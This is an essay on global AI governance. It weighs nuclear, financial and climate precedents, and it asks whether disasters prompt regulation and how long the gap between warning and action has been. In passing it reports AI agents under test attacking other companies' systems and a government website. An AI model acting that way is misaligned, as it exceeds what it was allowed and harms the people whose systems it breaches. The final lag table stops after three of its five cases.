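It is doubtful that countries need a catastrophe before they can agree on such institutions. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several important figures of the time thought stopping it was impossible. Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA had other purposes, including making nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and turning public attention away from its military uses. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee after something much smaller than a catastrophe, the failure of one German bank.

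Governments can create an institution without a shared fear of disaster, but without that fear they probably cannot give it strong powers over the leading countries. The IAEA never had such powers. An inspection agency, a financial-style standard-setter and a UN body would all face this problem, because each would need the consent of governments that do not see the same danger.

### Rules that arrive too late

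Cihon and colleagues use two rounds of trade talks to illustrate how slow international negotiation is. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force about a decade after negotiations began.

Institutions can also be hard to change. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. A global AI body that failed publicly might discredit better proposals that came later, and an ineffective one that survived might block them. The Institute for Law & AI's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* argues that many approaches will prove too static unless they adapt to changes in the technology, international law and politics.

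Governments can make rules easier to change by giving them an expiry date, agreeing in advance to renegotiate them, or stating a general principle and leaving the details for later. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, governments can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without every country having to ratify the change. An AI treaty could let a technical board adjust a compute threshold in the same way, if the United States and China were willing to be bound by the board's decisions.

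Afina and Lewis prefer the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, because governments revise its radio rules at regular conferences. But these conferences take place only every three or four years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than four years later AI agents were attacking other companies' systems. Bodies that issue only guidance can move faster, as the FSB did in 2026, but nobody has to follow that guidance. All three models involve this trade-off between speed and binding force.

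Technological change could also weaken the incentives that hold an agreement together. AI Frontiers describes nuclear export controls as a cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Today one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most cutting-edge chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms could let developers use fewer chips. Klyman and Piliero are more optimistic about controlling chips, because few countries can make them, but they think developers can do almost nothing to stop an openly released model from spreading.

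This is a serious problem for the schemes of Belfield and of Trager and colleagues, which both use access to chips to persuade countries to join. Chip controls might still last long enough for countries to set up an institution, but its members would need some other reason to stay once they could get chips elsewhere.

### The American case against any new global body

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this in the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator." Business Today reported that he also said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to restrict it with a new global structure.

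The United States had already taken this position in a statement of October 2025, which called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" (United States, 2025). Kratsios's main reason, which he gave in New Delhi in February 2026, was that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back the adoption of AI (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). He offered other countries "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as owning and using the best technology available for the benefit of their own people (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

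Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would make the rules about AI for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. This is the best part of his case, because voters can remove a legislature whose rules they dislike but have little influence over an international agency. But Australia's parliament cannot easily control how a Californian company like OpenAI trains and tests its agents, even though one of those agents got into an Australian government website. Britain's Ed Miliband, by contrast, told the Council that the companies themselves were right to warn that governments could not rely on them alone to prevent a disaster.

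Of the critics' four arguments, the third seems to matter most in Washington. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* attributes the American position partly to scepticism about large-scale risks, which Kratsios had dismissed as an "ideological fixation". Competition matters too, because a country in the lead has little reason to share control, and Trump said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and meant to stay there. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that states with a technological advantage broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare.

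The administration wants other countries to adopt American technology, and CSIS reports that its export policy also aims to spread American standards and models of governance. It therefore objects less to common rules than to sharing control over them. It also cooperates on narrower matters. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), a State Department official said in June 2026 that the US was talking to allies about joint responses to particular security threats. By October, the US had a limited agreement with China on AI incidents.

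China's public position, by contrast, is that it does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But neither China nor the United States signed an appeal by the leaders of more than 20 countries for binding safety measures, Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported.

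### The case for several overlapping institutions

Other critics want international governance but doubt that one body could provide it. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Climate policy already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific assessments, funds and smaller groups of countries.

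Klein and Patrick think AI needs institutions to build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits and protect collective security. They argue that dividing this work would let governments make progress on several problems at once, choose different members for each, and begin with voluntary commitments where a treaty is out of reach. A scientific panel could include every country, for example, while a few countries with advanced AI companies dealt with an urgent security problem.

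They also warn that institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and that governments may engage in forum shopping, taking a problem to whichever body suits them best. They say disagreement among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation in cyberspace.

Cihon and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as an example of poor coordination. After 1987 it encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to deal with the resulting harm to the climate. By contrast, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority over trade that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules.

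Cihon and colleagues see both benefits and risks in a central body, although people often cite their paper in favour of dispersed governance. A central body could save money and make it easier for poorer countries to take part, since they would have fewer meetings to attend. But it would probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. The paper concludes that a central body could be better or worse than several separate ones, depending on how well it is designed.

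Klein and Patrick wrote in 2024 that the search for a single institution had faded. Altman and others have since revived it, but the arrangements governments have built look more like a regime complex. The Center on International Cooperation described three kinds of activity in autumn 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, the agreement between the United States and China, and the UN's new processes for all countries. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding this kind of network and giving poorer countries more access to the bodies that write technical standards.

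The existence of such a network does not mean that it works. Cihon and colleagues suggest checking whether its parts contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. The results on the last test are poor so far. The UN had no system for reporting serious AI incidents when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and speakers at the Security Council were still asking for a shared reporting system that September.

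### The search for better precedents

Afina and Lewis recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and so does AI Frontiers. For AI, Afina and Lewis imagine a gradual release with audits and risk assessments. But the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, while developers sell one model for thousands of purposes, so the argument from AI's many uses applies here too. A check before sale would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked it. The FDA's rules on drug trials may be a more useful model, because companies generally need its permission before they test a new drug on people.

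AI Frontiers also recommends the ITU, ICAO and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It calls for governments to work through existing institutions instead of creating new ones, which is closer to Kratsios's position. Yet the ITU and ICAO are UN agencies founded on treaties, and the United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. Critics of the nuclear analogy can therefore favour the kind of international rule-making that the American government rejects.

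Klyman and Piliero doubt that anyone can contain AI, so they would concentrate on what governments do with it. They cite a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use cyber attacks to steal intellectual property, and propose a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They also cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous behaviour by warships without limiting the ships themselves and required each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly tell one another about dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Belfield, a leading supporter of the nuclear model, agrees with these two critics of it on advance notice of training runs, which he derived from the IAEA's system of declarations.

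## Did catastrophes create these institutions?

Many people who want strong rules for AI expect governments to adopt them only after a disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of an AI company had told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, expects something like this by the end of 2027. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, he imagines an AI-powered attack on the electricity supply and thinks it "may be enough to make people really pay attention", by which he means world leaders other than President Trump. Common Dreams' *Don't Wait, Regulate* quoted a bleaker prediction, that nothing will happen until AI "starts killing people".

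Others want governments to act before a catastrophe. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban on superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot" on the day the Security Council met in September 2026 (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). He had argued in Persuasion that June that governments could enforce a ban now, because training the largest models takes chips from very few suppliers and data centres that satellites can see. Within a few years, he added, better algorithms and chips might make the work too small to monitor. If he is right, governments that wait for a disaster may no longer be able to enforce the rules they adopt afterwards.

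His side has made some progress. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked Britain in February to lead an international pause. By September, legislators in both Britain and the United States had put forward bills to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The main objection to legislating early is that it would punish developers of existing systems for what later systems might do, as Reason argues of the American bill in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

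### What theories of policy change predict

Two theories from political science explain how a disaster could lead to new rules. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate processes in American government. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public opinion change what is politically possible. A policy window is Kingdon's term for the short period when someone can bring the three together. A disaster or a change of government can open one. Because windows close quickly, the proposals that succeed are usually those specialists had ready.

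Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are sudden, harmful, fairly rare, and known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and found that their effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. For example, Congress had argued about oil spill liability for about fifteen years before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

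Neither theory treats disasters as necessary or sufficient for new rules. Both suggest that a disaster gives an existing proposal more supporters, but that without a proposal and organised backers it produces mostly attention. Campaigners for early action can use the same logic. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti called the outcry "a prime opportunity" to start work on an international ban. ControlAI had already given congressional offices a draft bill.

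These predictions suggest three questions about any institution. Did the plan exist before the shock? Did the shock change who supported it? Did similar shocks elsewhere fail to produce such an institution? If the plan was older, the idea did not come from the shock, though the shock may have won it the votes it needed. If a similar shock produced no such institution, something besides the shock was necessary.

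### The United Nations, the IAEA and the financial reforms

The idea of the United Nations predates the Second World War, since the League of Nations already had a council, an assembly and a permanent staff. The war changed who supported such a body. The US Senate had kept the country out of the League. In September 1943, however, the House of Representatives voted 360 to 29 for the United States to take part in a post-war organisation with the power to keep the peace, and in July 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 to 2.

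The First World War also killed millions of people, yet the United States stayed out of the League of Nations, so a world war was not enough by itself to make the country join such an organization. The Second World War differed partly because Japan attacked American territory and partly because staying out of the League had not kept the country out of war. Roosevelt also involved senators from both parties in planning the United Nations, which Woodrow Wilson had largely failed to do for the League in 1919.

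The case that a catastrophe created the institution is much weaker for the IAEA. No nuclear accident led to its founding, and the bombing of Hiroshima was a deliberate act by the country that later proposed the agency. The physicist Niels Bohr had also urged international control of atomic energy on Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, before the bombing. Hiroshima put the idea at the top of the agenda, but the resulting Baruch Plan failed.

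Hiroshima was part of the background to everything governments did about nuclear weapons, but it does not explain why they agreed on an international atomic agency in 1956 after failing to in 1946. They changed their positions in the 1950s for other reasons, including the growing trade in reactors and the American threat to set up the IAEA without the Soviet Union.

Serious nuclear accidents happened just after the IAEA began, and governments did not respond by strengthening it. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. On 10 October, while the IAEA was holding its first General Conference in Vienna, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. Britain tightened its own licensing rules, but the fire did not lead to an international treaty on reactor safety. The Urals explosion could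 hardly have led to one, because the Soviet Union kept it secret for decades, and a disaster that nobody hears about cannot be a focusing event under Birkland's definition.

The American financial laws of the 1930s drew on older plans too. Kansas had regulated the sale of securities since 1911, Britain already required companies to publish prospectuses, and members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills for deposit insurance since 1886. The Depression greatly increased support for these ideas, partly because it led voters to elect a new president and Congress in 1932. President Roosevelt opposed deposit insurance at first but accepted it under pressure from Congress.

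Canada also had a stock market crash in 1929 and a severe depression, but none of its banks failed. It did not introduce national deposit insurance until 1967, and it still has no national securities regulator. In the United States, share prices fell by more than a fifth on a single day in October 1987, but the government created no new regulator in response. Bank failures and lost savings seem to have mattered more for deposit insurance than the 1929 crash, which is usually credited. American politics, as well as the crash, helped shape the federal securities laws.

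In 2007, the year before Lehman Brothers failed, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers. Congress created it through the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, when Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both houses. Only three Republican senators voted for the final bill. The financial crisis had helped put supporters of reform in office, but it did not persuade most Republicans.

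### Chernobyl and its conventions

Chernobyl is the clearest case of a disaster followed by a treaty. Early on 26 April 1986, operators at a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They had let the reactor's power fall too low and pulled out most of its control rods to raise it again. In this type of reactor, the reaction speeds up as cooling water turns to steam. The control rods also had graphite tips, which briefly increased the reaction as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

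Two workers died that night, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands and are disputed. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next day but told other countries nothing. On 28 April, monitors at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km away detected radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

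Foreign governments were angry about the silence as well as the accident. On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, called for a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an international early-warning system on 14 May. In July and August, experts in Vienna drafted two conventions, which the IAEA's General Conference adopted on 26 September.

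Under the Convention on Early Notification, a country must immediately tell others about an accident whose radiation could affect them. It must say what happened, when and where, and supply the information they need to protect people. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons accidents, although the five nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a country can ask for help and who pays for it, but does not oblige anyone to provide it. Neither convention sets rules for building or running reactors.

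The plans for both conventions existed before the accident. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, prompted partly by the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the drafters used them as a starting point. Chernobyl led states to turn these voluntary guidelines into law within five months. It clearly changed the Soviet position, although Gorbachev, who had come to power a year earlier, was already beginning to allow more openness. A different Soviet leader might have rejected the duty to notify.

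Rules on reactor safety took much longer and were weaker. After the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, Western governments worried about the old Soviet reactors there, and a conference in 1991 called for a treaty. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It requires members to have a nuclear regulator separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power, to review the safety of their plants, and to submit reports for other members to question. It has no inspectors, detailed technical standards or penalties. Much of the practical improvement came from the industry and national authorities, and Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* mentions upgraded reactors and better training and monitoring.

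Another nuclear disaster, the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, did not strengthen the treaty. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required countries to upgrade their existing plants to prevent long-term contamination. The United States and several others opposed it, and in February 2015 the members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

Chernobyl quickly produced duties that placed little burden on governments, while controls on the reactors themselves came later and remained weak. A comparable AI disaster might well produce a treaty on reporting incidents, but people who hope for an AI Chernobyl, or at least expect some good to come of one, have much less reason to expect an international limit on what companies may build.

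### The Montreal Protocol and action before the harm

In Persuasion, Miotti answers doubters by pointing out that people once called international cooperation on nuclear weapons impossible too. But governments agreed to the NPT more than twenty years after the United States used two atomic bombs. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a better precedent for his position, because governments agreed to it before most of the harm it was meant to prevent had happened.

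In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would make them release chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone from this cause.

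International negotiations began in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to extend the spray-can ban to other countries. The European Community, whose companies were large producers, preferred a cap on production capacity that would have let those companies keep growing. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The governments also agreed to keep working on a protocol that would set limits.

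Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent in the southern spring. No one had predicted such a large loss there. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

It is hard to say how much the ozone hole contributed to the agreement. The discovery made the danger vivid, but scientists established that CFCs were causing the hole only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence on the talks. Companies had also changed their position. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would support international limits. American manufacturers feared at the time that their government would act alone and leave foreign rivals free to sell CFCs.

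The plan for a protocol on CFCs came before the discovery of the ozone hole, and governments acted without a disaster that killed large numbers of people. But they had a measurement that all sides could check, and CFC producers expected to sell substitutes. AI resembles CFCs in having few leading producers, but it lacks both advantages.

People expect a disaster to be decisive partly because the evidence that AI is dangerous is disputed. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls the danger unsupported by any realistic understanding of the technology. It argues that a ban could block research that might protect people, for example by helping to develop a universal vaccine. An obvious catastrophe would make it much harder to claim that AI is harmless, though people could still disagree about the remedy. Anyone who wants governments to act earlier needs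 other evidence that opponents would accept, just as the ozone measurements were eventually accepted.

### What the statistics show

Case studies tend to favour disasters that led to change. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by covering 85 countries in a UN programme to reduce disaster risk, regardless of what those countries did after disasters. Governments scored their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 for minor achievement to 5 for comprehensive achievement. To measure policy change, the researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015.

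They then measured how bad the floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards of 2007–2011 were by each country's own standards. They counted events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, and divided each by the country's long-term average. A value of 2 means the period was twice as bad as usual.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but countries that had suffered more than usual did not make more progress. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and the result held when Nohrstedt and colleagues accounted for income, starting scores and hazard type. They also found large differences between countries with similar experiences, as the table shows.

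| Country | Measure | Level in 2007–2011 (average since 1980 = 1) | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Economic losses | 5.47 | +0.85 |
| Japan | Economic losses | 3.40 | 0 |
| Swaziland | People affected | 0.60 | +1.55 |
| Cabo Verde | People affected | 0.94 | +0.35 |
| Australia | Deaths | 2.94 | 0 |
| Canada | Deaths | 0.41 | +0.05 |

This is good evidence against the idea that more suffering reliably produces more reform. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because the disaster database includes events that killed as few as ten people, and most of those would not be focusing events in Birkland's sense. The timing also makes an effect harder to detect. If a country had a flood in 2008 and finished its reforms by 2010, those reforms would raise its earlier score and reduce the measured change.

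Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that governments graded themselves, and the grades can miss important reforms. Japan's score did not change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident. Yet in 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with a more independent one. The new regulator would usually count in this debate as an institution founded after a catastrophe.

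There is less evidence on AI itself. An analysis published online in 2026 combined a large database of news articles with Google search figures and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI rules and similar official actions rose from 0.15 a month before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards. This happened without a major AI disaster and during the most sustained period of positive news coverage in the data. The amount of news coverage did not help to predict regulation once public searches were taken into account.

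The analysis has serious weaknesses. Its monthly rates imply only about fifty AI events, and it counts each one equally, whether or not it was a binding law. News coverage, searches, AI capabilities and regulation were all rising together, and its tests could not show whether public attention led to the rules. It also gives two quite different figures for how long China typically took to regulate new AI capabilities. At most, it supports the claim that governments have become much more active on AI without a disaster. The European Union's AI Act is firmer evidence, because it is binding and the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. But the EU passed the law for its own market and did not need the United States or China to agree.

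### What evidence would settle the question

A better study would start by listing every banking crisis or reactor accident above a fixed size, before looking at what followed. For each one, researchers would record which proposals already existed and who supported them, then use votes and government archives to see who changed their minds and what reasons they gave in private. They would also need to include institutions that arose without such a shock, as ICAO may have done.

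Before the next serious AI incident, researchers could record each government's stated position on inspections, incident reporting and limits on training, and note which draft treaties are in circulation. If an incident then harmed some countries much more than others, they could compare how far each government's position moved. A large shift by the most affected governments towards a draft written before the incident would be good evidence for Kingdon's and Birkland's account.

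The claim that only a disaster will move governments would be disproved if the United States and China accepted binding, checkable limits on AI before it had caused mass harm. It would be harder to prove Miotti right about the danger. If governments banned superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, his critics could still say that none would have happened without the ban.

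## How long the gap between warning and action was

Four dates are enough to compare the delays: the first documented warning, the shock, the agreement on new rules, and the day those rules took effect. Historians rarely disagree about the last two, but the first is harder to determine because many people warned of each shock and someone has to choose which warning to count.

### War and the atomic bomb

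In Omaha on 8 September 1919, Woodrow Wilson predicted another world war within a generation unless countries agreed on a way to prevent it. He was touring the United States to win support for the League of Nations, whose covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for a version of the treaty with reservations attached, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Wilson helped defeat it by telling Democratic senators to reject the reservations.

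The warnings about nuclear weapons reached the men in charge quickly, but hardly anyone else heard them. Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned in England how far the bomb project had advanced. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), dated 22 May, he described the project to the prime minister and warned that it would change relations between countries. In a memorandum of 3 July, he warned more specifically that unless countries agreed in time to control the new materials, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the wartime allies to start talking before anyone used the bomb. The public learned of the memorandum only when Bohr quoted from it in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950).

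Roosevelt and Churchill could have started those talks, but when they met at Hyde Park, New York, eleven weeks after the memorandum, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb as a step towards international control. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), they also ordered enquiries into Bohr because they feared he would leak information to the Soviet Union. They planned to go on developing the technology together after the war, for commercial as well as military purposes, and international control would have meant sharing it.

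Few American officials knew what the two leaders had decided. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, described a White House meeting three days later. Roosevelt told his advisers that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge, had come to him worried about how governments would handle the project after the war. Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter meant. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement and had to ask the British for one, according to the State Department's notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

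Thirteen days into Harry Truman's presidency, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned him that other countries would almost certainly be able to build an atomic bomb eventually (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory predicted in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb. They argued that secrecy could not prevent the race for more than a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge, and that the United States could not monopolize uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was likely to have its own. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested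 a bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a surprise attack on a city would make other governments less likely to trust an American offer to give up the weapon.

James Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it. A government committee had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb against Japan without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, attached a note to the report eight weeks before Hiroshima. He objected that the scientists had not considered the lives the bomb might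 save, and that if the bomb was not used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

### The crash of 1929

Paul Warburg, a banker who had helped design the Federal Reserve, warned in his bank's annual report on 7 March 1929 that unrestrained speculation in shares, if it continued, would end in a collapse and a general depression. Critics accused him of undermining American prosperity.

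The Federal Reserve Board in Washington could have made it more expensive to borrow money to buy shares. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York repeatedly asked to raise its interest rate from 5 to 6 per cent, starting in February. The Board refused until August because it feared that a higher rate would hurt farmers and ordinary businesses, and it preferred to press banks not to lend to speculators. In late March, when loans to share buyers became scarce, Charles Mitchell of National City Bank, who was also a director of the New York Fed, announced that his bank would go on lending to them.

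Roger Babson, who sold business forecasts, told a conference in Massachusetts on 5 September that a crash was coming sooner or later and might be severe. Share prices fell by about 3 per cent that day. Irving Fisher, one of the best-known economists in the country, replied that prices might fall but would not crash. The crash began seven weeks after Babson's warning.

### The crisis of 2008

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American agency for futures and options. She was concerned about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond. In 1993 the agency had exempted many privately traded ones from most of its rules. On 7 May 1998 the CFTC (1998) asked for comments on whether to change that approach, now that the contracts had a total face value of over $28 trillion. It raised possible rules on capital,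 record-keeping and other matters but did not propose any. It was also open to widening the exemptions, and Born said the agency had no "preconceived results in mind".

Three more powerful officials objected the same day. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, who ran the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, expressed "grave concerns" in their *Joint Statement* (1998). They questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, feared that its action could cast doubt on the legal status of existing contracts, and offered to seek legislation.

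In the summer of 1998, Summers told a Senate committee that everyone with an interest in the market was seriously concerned about the CFTC's action (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony*). Born told the same committee that the Treasury's bill would prevent her agency from acting (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). Congress imposed a six-month moratorium that October, according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. In 2000, Congress passed a law that barred federal and state regulation of most of these derivatives contracts.

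Born had warned about the dangers of unregulated derivatives, according to a biographical note in her 2013 article. But in May 1998 her agency said only that derivatives could carry significant risks if people misused or misunderstood them. It did not predict that they could help bring down the financial system.

Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described something closer to what happened. They spoke in August 2003 at the central bankers' annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004), they argued that in a deregulated financial system, credit and asset prices could rise together for years while inflation stayed low. Central banks that responded only to near-term inflation would not act, and the eventual reversal could cause a financial crisis. They claimed only that this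 interpretation was reasonable and deserved further study. White later wrote that central bankers had considered such problems mainly the job of regulators.

In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the same symposium how the losses might arise. An investment manager could sell guarantees against borrowers defaulting, collect the premiums, and seem to earn high returns with no extra risk until a borrower defaulted. Managers would feel safe doing this if their competitors did it too, because they would not look worse than anyone else when it went wrong. Rajan thought that changes in finance might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", but that nobody would know how serious the problem was until something tested the system.

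Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, responded the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine" of trusting private interest and technological change in a stable economy. Three years later the government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold guarantees of the kind Rajan described and could not pay.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, found that regulators often had enough power but chose not to use it. Only the Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and it did not. Born, who had issued one of the best-known warnings, was one of the ten commissioners and so helped judge whether officials had ignored such warnings.

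*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011) asked how the financial industry's influence in Washington could explain similar failures in Britain, Germany, Iceland and several other countries. If Hennessey's doubt is justified, American officials might have made the crisis smaller by acting on the warnings, but not prevented it.

### Chernobyl

In 1983, tests at a new Chernobyl-type reactor at Ignalina, Lithuania, showed Soviet engineers that inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but he never did. Many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers concluded that those conditions had occurred, in almost every detail, just before the Chernobyl accident.

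### The lags

For the 2008 financial crisis, the table counts from Borio and White's warning because Born's agency did not name the danger. The table treats the Dodd-Frank Act as the agreement, and its rules as in force from the first requirement to put certain derivatives through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. For Chernobyl, the table uses the convention on reporting accidents.

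| Case | First warning | Shock | Agreement | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Wilson, 8 Sept 1919 | Invasion of Poland, 1 Sept 1939 | Charter signed, 26 June 1945 | 24 Oct 1945 |
| IAEA | Bohr, 3 July 1944 | Hiroshima, 6 Aug 1945 | Statute signed, 26 Oct 1956 | 29 July 1957 |
| Reforms after 1929 | Warburg, 7 March 1929 | Crash, 24 Oct 1929 | Securities Act, 27 May 1933 | July 1933 |
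| Reforms after 2008 | Borio and White, Aug 2003 | Lehman fails, 15 Sept 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | 11 March 2013 |
| Chernobyl convention | Reactor designer, late 1983 | Explosion, 26 April 1986 | Text adopted, 26 Sept 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 |

The next table gives the lags in years (y) and months (m), each rounded separately to the nearest month.

| Case | Warning to shock | Shock to agreement | Agreement to rules in force | Shock to rules in force | Warning to rules in force |
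|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 20y | 5y 10m | 4m | 6y 2m | 26y 2m |
| IAEA | 1y 1m | 11y 3m | 9m | 12y | 13y 1m |
| Reforms after 1929 | 8m | 3y 7m | 2m | 3y 9m | 4y 5m |
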